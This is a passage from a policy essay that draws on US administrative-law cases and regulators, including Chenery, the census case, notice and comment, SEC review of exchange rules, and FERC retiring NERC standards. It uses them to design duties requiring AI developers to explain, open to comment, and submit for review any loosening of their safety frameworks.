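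An appeals court will uphold a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason, since sending the case back would waste time. Frankfurter treated agencies differently because Congress had given the policy judgment to the SEC. If judges upheld the order on a theory the Commission had never adopted, they would be making the policy themselves. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, points out that the Supreme Court also upholds statutes on grounds Congress never stated, and argues that distrust of agency lawyers does not fully explain the stricter rule for agencies.

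Frankfurter's argument applies poorly to AI developers, because Congress has not given them any policy judgment to make. But the practical case for the rule still holds, because a company's lawyers can find a decent reason for almost any change afterward, and that reason won't show whether anyone considered it before the decision.

Justice Hugo Black pointed out in his dissent that the rule has an obvious weakness, because the SEC could simply reissue the order with "more words". In 1945 the SEC reached the same result, this time explaining that managers control dividends, accounting and the reorganization plan, that they could use these powers to encourage the public to sell cheaply, and that proving afterwards that nobody had been harmed would be practically impossible. The Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947. Justice Robert Jackson, joined by Frankfurter, protested that the order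 and the evidence were the same as before, and that judicial review had become "a hopeless formality". He also mocked the majority for deferring to the SEC's experience with a problem the agency had never faced.

So the managers won their first case but still lost their profit. The public got a better explanation, from which other managers could learn what danger the SEC saw and which critics could dispute. It is doubtful that this was worth several years of litigation.

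### Affidavits written for the lawsuit

In 1969 the Secretary of Transportation gave final approval to a six-lane highway through Overton Park in Memphis. It would destroy 26 of the park's 342 acres and cut the zoo off from the rest. Federal law allowed him to fund it only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative and the plan did everything possible to limit the harm. He never said why the project met those conditions. When residents and conservation groups sued, the government produced affidavits written for the lawsuit.

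In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe*, Justice Thurgood Marshall (1971) called these affidavits post hoc rationalizations, justifications first offered after the decision. He sent the case back for the trial judge to review everything the Secretary had before him when he decided. Because the Secretary had made no findings at the time, the judge could also question the officials involved. If the Secretary had made findings, the challengers would have needed a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before the judge could question anyone. Marshall also let the Secretary write up his findings late, but told the judge to read them critically.

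This gives officials a good reason to explain themselves promptly. A drafter could give developers the same incentive by limiting later inquiry if they fully explain a change on the day they make it, and letting a reviewer question the people who made the change if they give no explanation that day.

### The census citizenship question

In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship, which no census had done since 1950. His department's Census Bureau estimated that the question would lead about 630,000 more households not to respond. The census determines how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives and affects how much federal money it receives, so a group of states, cities and others sued. The only reason Ross had given for the question was that the Justice Department had asked for citizenship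 data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

The government first gave the trial court a record that included the Justice Department's request. It soon added a memo in which Ross disclosed that he had been considering the question since early 2017 and that his department had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The challengers demanded the rest of the record and got more than 12,000 pages of internal material.

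The evidence described in the Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) showed that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross began working on the census citizenship question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question, but thought his job was to "find the best rationale". The director tried to get the Department of Homeland Security and then the Justice Department's immigration office to request the question, though neither enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division showed interest only after Ross contacted the Attorney General, and its request letter drew heavily on contributions from Ross's staff and advisers. The Justice Department then declined to meet with the Census Bureau to discuss other ways of getting the data. According to the trial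 court in *New York v. U.S. Dep't of Commerce*, the Attorney General had forbidden the meeting.

Chief Justice Roberts was the only justice in the majority on both main questions. He and four conservative colleagues held that Ross had weighed the evidence reasonably and explained his choice, but he agreed with the four liberals that the explanation was not genuine. Roberts accepted that officials come into office with preferences, look for allies and ask lawyers to find legal support for what they want to do. A court can't reject a decision just because politics also influenced it. But voting rights enforcement was the only reason Ross gave, and it "seems to have been contrived".

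The Court did not ban the question or say what the real reason was, so Ross was free to try again with a better explanation. But as SCOTUSblog reported, the government had repeatedly said it had to finalize the form by the end of June, and the ruling came on June 27. Ross had days to act, whereas the SEC could take two years over its second order in *Chenery*. The 2020 census went ahead without the question. Sending a decision back can therefore stop it altogether if time is short, or if new people have taken charge, as they had after the airbag case.

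### The dissenters' warning

Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Kavanaugh, wrote that the Court had never before cancelled an agency's decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He thought the evidence showed at most that Ross had several reasons, though a distrustful judge could arrange it to look like a conspiracy. Five other Justice Department lawyers had reviewed the letter, and Ross had changed his plan after hearing the Census Bureau's objections.

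He also warned that opponents could attack almost any major decision this way, because most involve outside allies, reluctant staff and pressure from above. He cited the FCC's 2015 internet rules, which a dissenting commissioner had blamed on President Obama's instructions. Justice Alito added that any of about 1,000 trial judges might now order the questioning of Cabinet officers.

Thomas is right that wanting a result early proves little, because people who propose loosening a safeguard usually want to do so before they have all the evidence. But he and Roberts were closer on the law than their opinions suggest. Thomas allowed, at least for the sake of argument, that a decision might be arbitrary if the stated reason had played no part in it. Roberts believed this was such a case. They disagreed mainly about whether the documents proved it and whether the Court should have considered all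 of them.

### Findings of pretext since 2019

Proving pretext is still difficult. *The Limits of Deference* (McPherson, 2026) describes what can persuade a court to look behind an agency's explanation: unexplained departures from normal practice, inconsistencies in the record, and public statements that contradict the official reason.

Trial judges nevertheless repeatedly found improper motives in 2025. Just Security's *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) counted 68 cases with findings of arbitrary and capricious conduct by that November, and listed 23 entries under pretext and retaliation. Many of these concern constitutional claims, such as retaliation against law firms, and several are preliminary rulings. But some are more like the census case. One judge found that the Department of Homeland Security had given pretextual reasons for ending protection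 from deportation for people from Nepal, Honduras and Nicaragua.

In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that had blocked the government from cutting such protection short for Venezuelans and Haitians. The majority did not rule on whether the government's explanation was adequate, but Judge Mendoza wrote separately that officials had been so open about their hostility that bad faith was easy to show. In February a judge in Washington postponed the end of the Haitians' protection. She thought the challengers would probably prove that racial hostility, not national security, motivated the decision. The Supreme Court agreed in March to review that case.

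Judges in these cases could draw on what officials had said in public. If a developer's executives say less publicly, outsiders may have nothing to check the official explanation against. A duty on developers therefore has to create some of the evidence itself.

### Four provisions for a duty on developers

The simplest provision would require the developer to publish its reasons by the day the change takes effect. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, instead allows 30 days after a change, which is long enough to write a justification that nobody had in mind when the change was made. A developer may sometimes have to act within hours, for instance if a safeguard turns out to help attackers. It could then publish a few sentences immediately and add details later, as long as the details only expand on the original reasons.

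The developer should also preserve its internal record, including drafts, test results, objections from staff and messages about the timing. The census case would probably have failed without those 12,000 pages. But an engineer who expects outsiders to read her messages may not write that a safeguard is useless, or that the company is removing it for the wrong reasons. She may phone a colleague instead, or copy in a lawyer so that the company can claim the message is privileged. Requiring preservation but not publication would reduce this problem. An outside reviewer could see the formal findings and test results in every case, but private messages only after other evidence suggested bad faith.

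The person who made the decision could sign a statement that the published reasons are the ones they acted on. A signature alone would not have helped with the census, since Ross issued his reasons in his own name. A later memo exposed him by disclosing when he had started and whom his department had asked. A useful statement would therefore give the same kind of detail, including who first proposed the change, when, and for what stated reason. It would also need a penalty for lying. SB 53 bans some false statements, but a vague account of one's own motives is hard to prove false. If a board makes the decision, its members may have voted for different reasons, and the statement should record those differences rather than invent a shared reason.

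Finally, the duty could bar the developer from defending a change with reasons it adds later. The developer should still be able to publish new evidence or make a fresh decision. Kirstjen Nielsen had the same choice when she tried to repair the explanation for ending DACA. If the weaker safeguard stays in force while the developer rewrites its reasons, the developer loses little by getting them wrong. Restoring the old safeguard in the meantime would give it a strong incentive to get them right the first time, but a badly written explanation could then undo a good change.

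All of this would give lawyers more influence over the text. They would tell the company to list every conceivable reason, because it could not add any later, and to phrase each one blandly. Black warned of something similar when he wrote that demands for detailed findings could trap agencies in a "quagmire of minutiae". A long list also makes pretext harder to prove. Ross's decision was vulnerable because he gave only one reason, and it might have survived if he had given several.

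A developer could instead be required to say which reasons were decisive and, for each of the others, whether it would have made the change without it. This would also help with mixed motives, which will be common. Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally is about safety, but it also suits a company that wants to keep up with its rivals, and the people who made the argument may not know how much each consideration influenced them. A duty to explain can't require them to know this, but it can require them to disclose that the change also helps the business, so that readers know to examine the evidence for the safety argument more closely.

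### Signs a reader can check

Someone without access to a developer's files can still look for signs of pretext, such as a change made just before a deadline that the developer would have missed under the old rule. The timing alone is weaker evidence when deadlines are more frequent. If a developer makes changes at random times, about 1 in 12 will fall in the month before a deadline if there is one deadline a year, and 1 in 3 will if there are four, evenly spaced. If 80% of changes meant to escape a deadline fall in that month, such a change is almost ten times as likely as an innocent one to have this timing with one deadline a year, but only 2.4 times as likely with four. Evidence that the developer was going to miss the deadline would count for much more.

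Another sign that a developer's stated reasons may not be its real ones is that they change with the audience. A developer might tell the public that a test was scientifically worthless, tell investors that dropping it will speed up releases, and tell staff that there was no budget for it. All three may be true, and companies often stress different things to different people. It is more suspicious if the reasons conflict with each other or with what the company does, for example if it still cites the test to reassure a customer after calling it worthless.

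A reader can also check whether the stated reason would justify a broader change than the one the developer made. Suppose a company says it is removing a filter because attackers can easily get around it, but removes it only for its three largest customers. If the filter doesn't work, that is true for every customer, so something else must explain why the company chose those three. They may have complained about blocked requests, or they may have good safeguards of their own. Either could be a respectable reason, but the company should have to say which reason it acted on.

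## Inviting comment before a change takes effect

If a developer publishes its reasons on the day a change takes effect, critics can dispute them only after the old safeguard is gone. Federal agencies usually have to hear objections before a change takes effect, through a process called notice and comment. This process can reveal mistakes while they are still easy to fix, but it takes time, and legal scholars have argued for more than thirty years about how much time.

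### From proposal to final rule

Under Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency proposing a rule publishes a notice that identifies its legal authority and either the proposed text or the issues involved. It then lets people submit "written data, views, or arguments" (as reprinted by the National Archives). The Act sets no minimum comment period, though agencies often allow 30 to 60 days. After considering the comments, the agency publishes the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. It can skip the proposal and the comments if it has good cause.

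Judges have since made the procedure much more demanding. They expect an agency to disclose the data behind its proposal and to answer any comment that could change the outcome. The final rule must also be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that people could have anticipated it. Suppose an agency proposes to replace monthly inspections with quarterly ones. It could probably settle on inspections every two months, but it could not abolish inspections without a new proposal, because people who found quarterly inspections acceptable had no reason to comment.

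Under this requirement, an agency that learns a lot from the comments may have to start again, so it has a reason to decide before asking for them. Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, complains that officials must draft a proposal that anticipates a final rule they may not finish for years. A duty on AI developers could reduce this problem by making a developer start again only if it decides to loosen a safeguard more than it proposed.

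### The cement tests

The duty to disclose data comes from a dispute over limits on cement dust. In December 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a final rule limiting new cement plants to 0.30 pounds of dust per ton of material fed into the kiln, based partly on tests at existing plants. More than 200 parties had commented on the proposal, but they had seen only a summary of the tests. EPA did not release the details until April 1972.

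EPA had reported emissions of about 0.20 pounds per ton in one test at a Pennsylvania plant. One manufacturer gave the details of the test to Ralph Striker, an engineer who had designed emission controls for cement plants. Striker thought the sampling was faulty and calculated about 0.40, which would put the plant over the limit. The federal appeals court in Washington sent the case back so that EPA could respond to his analysis, but EPA only added it to the file.

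The court then sent the case back again. Leventhal (1973), in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus*, wrote for the court that an agency should not base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, is "known only to the agency". It should disclose the basis of a proposal when it publishes it, or as soon as possible afterwards if a legal deadline prevents this. But he required EPA to answer a comment only if it showed why an alleged mistake might have affected the result, as Striker's had.

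The Act does not mention a duty to disclose data, and in 1978 the Supreme Court told lower courts to stop adding procedures to it. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, later questioned whether *Portland Cement* had a sound legal basis. A duty for AI developers should therefore require disclosure explicitly. Otherwise a developer could announce that its tests show a filter is unnecessary without releasing the data, and commenters would be unable to check the tests, as the cement companies were before April 1972.

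### The concern EPA did not answer

In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court halted a major rule because EPA had probably failed to address a concern raised by commenters. The rule limited pollution that drifts across state borders from power plants and factories in 23 states. EPA had assumed that all 23 would take part when it decided which controls were worth their cost. Commenters warned that some states might drop out, and courts later removed about half of them. EPA had added only a clause that kept the rule in force for whichever states remained.

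The justices voted five to four to put the rule on hold while the lawsuit continued, as Howe reported in *Supreme Court blocks EPA’s ‘Good Neighbor’ air pollution rule*. Justice Gorsuch accepted that EPA might have a good explanation for keeping the same limits when the rule covered fewer states, but he wrote that "it does not appear in the final rule" (quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Grants Stay Suspending EPA’s “Good Neighbor” Emissions-Regulation Plan*, 2024).

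Justice Barrett, who dissented with the three liberal justices, objected that no one had raised this point with EPA. According to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, she accused the majority of recasting the comments so that they appeared to raise it. She also thought the limits did not depend on the number of states, as Midpage's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* summarizes her opinion.

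Barrett's first objection matters a great deal for AI developers. If a vague remark in a long comment can stop a change months later, a developer's lawyers will answer every remark at length, and opponents will have a reason to hide their best argument. A fairer rule would require commenters to state objections clearly. If the developer missed one, the rule would give the developer a short time to answer it before anyone could cancel the change. A duty to answer comments also does not necessarily favor safety. In this case, EPA was tightening its rules, and the challengers included the companies it was regulating.

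### Who comments, and what it changes

Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of EPA, compared notice and comment to Japanese Kabuki theater because it is a stylized display of something that really happens elsewhere. He thought no administrator who sincerely wanted advice would seek it this way.

Some evidence supports his view. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution and found that the agency spent an average of four years preparing a proposal and only a year and a half on the rule after proposing it. Companies and trade associations wrote the great majority of the comments. In another set of rules, Department of the Interior officials completed almost nine in ten of the proposals they published. Comments therefore seldom stop a proposal, though that figure doesn't show how often they improve one.

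People with power over the agency seem to have more success in changing its rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) at 12 draft rules that the White House had reviewed. The reviews led to changes in 10 of them, including changes to the text of the rule itself in five cases.

An agency may regret dismissing a comment, as the Labor Department did with a comment from car dealers about overtime. A regulator or journalist could likewise use a comment on an AI framework, even if the developer dismissed it.

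But the commenters would probably be different. Companies comment on pollution rules because they have to obey them, whereas an AI developer would write and obey its own rule. Its critics would mostly be researchers, campaigners and rivals. Few of them could afford an engineer like Striker, so it is more important that the developer publish its evidence in a form they can use.

### Does the procedure make rules too slow?

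Critics of notice and comment say it has "ossified". They argue that agencies spend so long preparing for lawsuits that they make too few rules, take years over each one, and put off repairing old ones. Elliott introduced the word at a conference in 1990, and Thomas McGarity's 1992 article made it famous. A main example is NHTSA, the agency in the airbag case. It lost six of twelve court cases about its rules but only one about a recall, and gradually shifted from writing safety rules to recalling defective cars.

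In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) checked whether such examples were typical. They collected 2,718 final rules that the Department of the Interior issued from 1950 to 1990 and matched each to its proposal. They compared the years before 1976 with the years after, when courts and presidents were supposed to have slowed rulemaking.

The department's output of rules rose by more than half between the two periods, and it completed about the same share of its proposals. But it finished only about 40% of rules within 200 days of proposing them, down from about 80% before 1976. It still finished 65% within a year and about 90% within two, and only 17 rules in the whole collection took five years or more.

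The public waited longer but also got fuller explanations. A typical final rule from the National Park Service grew from about 850 words to about 4,000. In 1959 the Park Service could deal with the public's views by stating only that it had considered "all relevant matters presented", without saying what they were or whether there had been any.

In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, Yackee and Yackee (2010) had already studied every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006. They concluded that the evidence largely contradicted the ossification thesis, and that procedural requirements might even speed up some rules. Similarly, a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules, described in The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012), found almost no relationship between White House review and how long a rule took.

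Pierce replied that Yackee and Yackee had tested the wrong claim. He accepted that agencies can issue uncontroversial, low-stakes rules quickly, but argued that ossification affects the hundred or so rules a year with large economic stakes. He also objected that they had measured time only from the proposal, which leaves out the years of preparation before it. Using the ratio from the 90 EPA rules, he estimated that most of Interior's rules had actually taken six to eight years.

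That estimate is hard to believe, because it extrapolates from complicated rules on toxic pollution to thousands of routine ones. But Pierce is right about when to start counting, and studies of the whole process find much longer times.

| Rules studied | Time from start to finish |
|---|---|
| 16 significant rules from several agencies (GAO, 2009) | Just over 4 years on average; from about 1 year to nearly 14 |
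| The four of these from the Securities and Exchange Commission | Just over 1 year on average |
| Workplace safety standards, 1981 to 2010 | More than 7 years on average; from 15 months to 19 years |
| Economically significant rules, all agencies | About 2.5 years on average; almost 4 at EPA |

The workplace figures come from GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), and the last row comes from a Public Citizen study reported in Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). None of these figures isolates the effect of public comment, because agencies also have to estimate costs and paperwork and wait for White House review. Officials told GAO that shifting priorities could also delay a rule.

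William Jordan followed up 61 cases from 1985 to 1995 in which the appeals court in Washington had sent a rule back. He found that agencies saved at least part of what they wanted in all but five, and many did so fairly quickly by explaining the rule better. Old rules that no court has touched may be a bigger problem. Experts told GAO that the workplace safety agency needed a new law to let it update its outdated health standards together instead of analyzing each hazard separately.

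The studies suggest that routine rules move reasonably fast and that important, contested ones often take years, with most of that time passing before the public sees anything. An AI developer would have less to do than EPA, since it would be changing one company's policy without White House review. Delaying a loosening also keeps the old safeguard in place, which protects the public if the safeguard works but prolongs the harm if it doesn't. If the duty covered only loosenings, developers could still tighten their frameworks immediately.

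### Four ways to consult on an AI framework

A drafter could require public comment before a change, review by a closed panel of experts, public comment afterwards, or a fixed wait between announcing a change and making it. AI complicates all four options because models improve quickly, some of the evidence would help attackers, and anyone can now use AI to write thousands of plausible comments.

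| Option | Fast-moving capabilities | Security-sensitive detail | Mass comments written by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public comment first | Adds weeks to each change | The developer must withhold some evidence | A serious burden without limits |
| Closed expert panel | Can respond in days | The panel can see everything | Not a problem |
| Comment afterwards | No delay | The developer must withhold some evidence | The same burden, with less reason to read them |
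| Fixed wait | A short, predictable delay | The developer can publish only the text and its reasons | No comments to answer |

Agencies' experience with inviting comment after a change is discouraging. A later GAO report, also called *Federal Rulemaking*, recounts GAO's review of a sample of 1,338 final rules. When agencies issued major rules without a proposal, they often asked for comments afterwards but did not always respond, and so missed a chance to improve the rules. A developer that has already made a change has even less reason than an agency to reopen it.

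A fixed waiting period takes little effort to run and gives employees and customers time to react, but nobody has to answer them. A closed panel can examine evidence that would be dangerous to publish, but its members may become too friendly with the company, and outsiders would have to trust their conclusions without seeing the evidence. The best arrangement is probably public comment, with a small panel to review evidence that can't be safely published.

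For example, a developer might publish that testers got past its filter in 4 of 200 attempts, along with how it chose the testers and how long they had. It would give details of the attacks that worked only to the panel, which would then report publicly on whether the published version was a fair summary. Striker's objection concerned how EPA took its measurements, so a developer should not be able to withhold its whole testing method just because one part is sensitive.

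Mass comments were a problem before chatbots could write them. When the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Many of these were copies or simple variations, which software can group, but AI can produce 10,000 comments that each make a slightly different technical point.

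The developer should therefore have to answer arguments regardless of how many people make them. Leventhal's test helps by excluding comments that don't explain why a mistake would matter. Commenters could also be required to verify their identity and put their main objections on one page. The developer could use AI to sort the remaining comments, but the developer would then be choosing which critics to hear. Publishing all the comments would let others check the sorting, and the panel could decide which objections need an answer.

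### A timetable in days

One way to combine public comment with a panel is a 65-day process for ordinary loosenings of a commitment. The old commitment stays in force until the last day.

| Step | Ordinary loosening | Urgent loosening |
|---|---|---|
| Developer gives the panel its full evidence | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Panel decides whether the change is urgent | Not needed | Day 1 |
| Temporary change takes effect | Not allowed | Day 2 |
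| Developer publishes the proposal, reasons and evidence | Day 0 | Day 2 |
| Panel reports on whether the published evidence is fair | Day 10 | Day 12 |
| Comments close | Day 30 | Day 32 |
| Panel lists the objections that need answers | Day 35 | Day 37 |
| Developer publishes its answers and the final text | Day 50 | Day 52 |
| Final text takes effect | Day 65 | Day 67 |
| Temporary change lapses if there is no final text | Not needed | Day 70 |

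If the panel finds the published evidence misleading, the developer would have to correct it and start the 30 days again.

A change should count as urgent only if keeping the safeguard is doing serious harm, for instance if a filter is blocking doctors during an outbreak. A rival's product launch would not qualify. The temporary change should suspend only the part of the commitment that does the harm. In the outbreak example, that might mean lifting the filter only for verified hospitals. But a developer has to be able to meet the standard of proof within a day. The workplace safety agency can issue emergency standards, yet it issued none between 1983 and GAO's 2012 report because it found the necessary evidence too hard to assemble.

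Anthropic could have held a 65-day public comment period on its largest revision, which removed the promise to pause, without delaying the new policy. The period would have fitted into the three months when staff were already reading near-final drafts. Sixty-five days may still seem long to a company that releases models every few months. Consecutive comment periods for all five versions of the policy from February to July 2026 would have taken 325 days, so Anthropic would have had to combine the changes that loosened the policy or let the periods overlap.

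## A regulator reviews a private body's reasons: the SEC and stock exchanges

Public comment lets outsiders object to a change, but the organization making the change still decides whether they are right. American stock exchanges are private companies that write their own rules, but the SEC, which regulates securities markets, reviews their reasons for changing those rules and can reject many of the changes. This is the closest working model for a regulator that reviews AI developers' reasons, and the SEC handles well over a thousand proposals a year.

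An exchange is one kind of self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private body that makes rules for its members under a regulator's supervision. Others include FINRA, which oversees brokers, and the clearing agencies that settle trades.

### What an exchange has to file

Section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act (*Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* in the U.S. Code) covers any "change in, addition to, or deletion from" the rules of a self-regulatory organization (SRO). An exchange must therefore file a proposal to drop a protection, just as it would to add one. *The stock exchange rulemaking firehose* (Tierney 2023) explains that an SRO must also file any new policy, practice or interpretation that its existing rules do not "reasonably and fairly" imply. Had that test applied to Anthropic in 2026, the company could not have avoided a filing just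 by calling its reworded threshold a clarification.

The SRO explains and justifies a proposed rule change on Form 19b-4. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2025) lists what the form must contain: the terms of the change, its purpose and legal basis, how it relates to existing rules, its effects on competition and on different parts of the market, and a summary of any written comments the SRO received. The SRO must also post the proposal on its website within two business days.

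The SRO must show that the change is consistent with the Act. Under the SEC's rules of practice (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012), a "mere assertion" of consistency is not enough, nor is pointing out that another SRO has a similar rule. If AI legislation included the same provision, a developer could not justify a weaker safeguard simply by showing that a competitor had one.

The SEC then publishes the proposal, which starts the clock.

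| Days after publication | What happens |
|---|---|
| 21 | Comments usually close |
| 30 | The SEC may approve the change from now on (earlier only for good cause) |
| 45 | The SEC must approve the change, reject it or open proceedings |
| 90 | Latest date for that step, if the SEC gives reasons for an extension or the SRO agrees to one |
| 180 | The SEC must decide any case in which it opened proceedings |
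| 240 | Latest date for that decision, on the same conditions |

When the SEC opens proceedings, it must tell the SRO why it might reject the change and give it a hearing. It must approve the change if it finds the change consistent with the Act and reject it otherwise, including when the evidence leaves the SEC in doubt. But if the SEC misses a deadline, the change counts as approved. A drafter could reverse that default for AI safeguards, so that a proposal to loosen one would fail if the regulator missed the deadline. The drawback is that an overworked or hostile regulator could then block any loosening by ignoring it.

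The SEC compares the new rule with the Act, not with the old rule. An exchange whose rule is stricter than the Act requires can therefore loosen it without proving that the weaker version is better.

### Changes that take effect on filing

Many changes don't need SEC approval. An SRO can put a change into effect on the day it files if it designates the change as an interpretation of an existing rule, a fee, or a matter of internal administration. In 1994 the SEC extended this treatment to certain non-controversial changes and minor changes to computer systems (SEC 2008). Changes in one category must still wait 30 days before they operate, unless the SEC shortens the delay. The SRO gives almost the same explanation on this fast track as on the ordinary one, but the SEC doesn't have to find the explanation adequate.

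The SEC has 60 days from filing to suspend a fast-track change, and if it does, it must open proceedings. For example, the SEC (2021) suspended exchange fees for a market data feed. A suspension does not undo what happened while the change was in force. That is tolerable for a fee, since the harm is a few weeks of overcharging, but not for a change that could let someone steal an AI model.

In 2010, Congress widened the fast track through the Dodd-Frank Act to include fees charged to people who were not members of the SRO. It also changed the law so that eligible changes "shall" rather than "may" take effect on filing, according to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code. Before the Act, the SEC could cancel a fast-track change outright, a power called abrogation. The SEC's *Rules of Practice* (2011) explains that Dodd-Frank removed this power, so to block a change the SEC now has to suspend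 it and open a case against it.

Tierney collected 23,862 notices about SRO rules from 2000 to 2022 and found that 57.3% concerned changes that took effect on filing. This probably understates the share of proposals that go through the fast track, because one proposal can generate several notices. If each ordinary proposal generated two notices, one for the proposal and one for the decision, and each fast-track change generated one, about 73% of proposals went through the fast track.

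The SEC has ended a similar procedure. Exchanges that jointly run market plans could once put new fees into effect as soon as they filed them. In *Rescission of Effective-Upon-Filing Procedure for NMS Plan Fee Amendments* (2019), the SEC proposed to require public comment and its own approval first, and it issued a final rule in 2020.

A drafter who wants a fast track for changes to AI frameworks should exclude interpretations, because a developer can loosen a safeguard just by reinterpreting it. Corrections of typos and changes to job titles could safely take effect at once.

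### How closely the SEC has to look

An SRO's explanation is of little use if the regulator just repeats it. The D.C. Circuit objected to this in *NetCoalition v. SEC* (2010), where the SEC had approved a fee for market data, relying partly on what the exchange had told it. The court cancelled the approval because the record did not support it, and saw little value in the exchange's "self-serving views".

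The judges were harsher seven years later. The Options Clearing Corporation (OCC), the only clearing agency for options listed on American exchanges, had decided it needed a larger financial cushion. It had $25 million and wanted another $222 million at once, plus $117 million it could call on later. The five exchanges that owned OCC would supply the money and receive dividends from roughly half of OCC's surplus fees in return. OCC had previously refunded all of its surplus fees to the firms that paid them. Seven other exchanges owned no shares and would get no dividends. Two of them joined a clearing firm and a trading firm in suing the SEC for approving the plan.

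The SEC had found the dividends reasonable because OCC's board, with help from outside experts, had found them so. Chief Judge Merrick Garland (2017), in *Susquehanna International Group, LLP v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, objected that the SEC had not identified these experts, described their analysis, or explained how anyone had weighed the dividends against the owners' risks. The SEC's lawyers argued that it could trust OCC's process because the board had negotiated the plan at arm's length. Garland pointed out that the owners who received the dividends also sat on the board, and that only four of the nine directors representing clearing firms had voted for the plan. The SEC had also misdescribed one of the plan's features. He held that its "unquestioning reliance" on OCC was not enough, and that it should have reviewed OCC's analysis critically or done its own.

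Hammond (2016), in *Double Deference in Administrative Law*, had criticized courts for deferring to agencies that themselves defer to private rule-makers. Under *Susquehanna*, the regulator cannot simply defer to the private body. A statute could adopt this holding by requiring an AI regulator to publish its own findings and identify the evidence it checked.

The court's remedy was much weaker than its reasoning. It left the plan in force while the SEC reconsidered, because the challengers themselves had said that unwinding it would be a "logistical nightmare". In February 2019, the SEC rejected the plan in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Options Clearing Corporation; Order Disapproving Proposed Rule Change* because OCC had not supplied enough information to show that it complied with the Act. FIA's *OCC returns 110 million exchanges after SEC rejects capital plan* reports that OCC then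 returned its owners' capital. But the plan had operated since 2015, so a change that OCC never adequately justified lasted more than three years, about as long as AI safety frameworks have existed.

A regulator also has to justify a refusal. In *Grayscale Investments* (2023), as Tierney describes it, an exchange asked to list a fund that held Bitcoin. The SEC refused, citing the risk of fraud and manipulation, though it had approved very similar funds based on Bitcoin futures. The D.C. Circuit found the inconsistency arbitrary. The same principle would protect AI developers from favoritism, since a regulator that let one company drop a test would need a reason for making another keep it.

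In *Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment v. SEC* (2024), the Fifth Circuit cancelled an SEC approval for a different reason. The Nasdaq rule at issue required listed companies to have a certain number of women and minority or LGBTQ directors, or explain why they did not. The court held, nine to eight, that the SEC had no authority to approve it. According to Arnold & Porter's *5th Circuit Vacates SEC Approval of NASDAQ Board Diversity Rules* (2024), the majority called the duty to explain "a public-shaming penalty" rather than a disclosure requirement. Dechert's *Fifth Circuit Strikes Down Nasdaq Diversity Disclosure Rule* (2024) says the majority read the Act as mainly about unfair practices and excessive speculation. BCLP's *Nasdaq concedes invalidation of board diversity rule by divided fifth circuit* (2024) reports that Nasdaq told its listed companies it would not seek further review.

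In *Alliance* the SRO had added a requirement, and the court struck it down because the regulator had no authority to approve it. A law on AI frameworks could largely avoid this problem by requiring approval only when a developer loosens its framework. Exchanges need permission to add rules because those rules bind other companies, whereas a developer that tightens its framework mostly restricts itself. The regulator would still need clear authority to refuse a change that loosens the framework, so the law should name the dangers the safeguards are meant to address.

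### Retiring rules for the power grid

Power grid regulation is a more direct example of loosening rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private body, writes mandatory reliability standards for companies that run the grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve a standard before anyone can enforce it, and must also approve any decision to retire it.

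NERC reviewed its standards for efficiency and in June 2019 asked FERC to retire about 77 requirements. In January 2020 FERC proposed to retire 74 of them. Its final decision that September, Order No. 873, *Electric Reliability Organization Proposal to Retire Requirements in Reliability Standards* (2020), retired only 18. This removed four standards completely and trimmed five others, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Accepts Removal of 18 NERC Requirements*.

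FERC deferred most of the rest, which belonged to six standards on calculating how much spare capacity a transmission line has. According to FERC (2023), NERC argued that these calculations mainly served power trading, and that operators keep the grid reliable by watching actual flows. FERC did not retire the six standards until October 2023. By then it had adopted business standards that covered some of the same subjects, according to MRO's *FERC Order 902 Retires Six NERC Modeling Data and Analysis MOD Reliability*.

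FERC also returned one revised standard to NERC. The revision would have deleted a requirement, known as R8, that companies share the operating limits of their equipment with the people who plan and run the grid. FERC (2020) had concerns about losing R8, and it had to return the whole revision because the law does not let it approve part of a revised standard and reject the rest.

FERC considered the parts of the proposal separately, which courts had faulted NHTSA for not doing with airbags. It also kept some old rules until a substitute was in place. An AI regulator should be able to do both, and to approve the sound parts of a revision immediately. However, the six deferred standards took more than four years from request to retirement. That may be acceptable for transmission lines, which change slowly, but an AI developer that had to run an obsolete test for four years would have a legitimate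 complaint.

### Rubber stamps and paperwork

Critics say regulators approve nearly everything private rule-makers send them. In 2021, SROs filed 1,456 proposals with the SEC, which rejected 20, or about 1.4%. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures markets, has a weaker mandate and fewer resources than the SEC. Fischer (2016) found that 94% of the changes proposed by the National Futures Association, the industry's SRO, from 2003 to 2012 went through unmodified.

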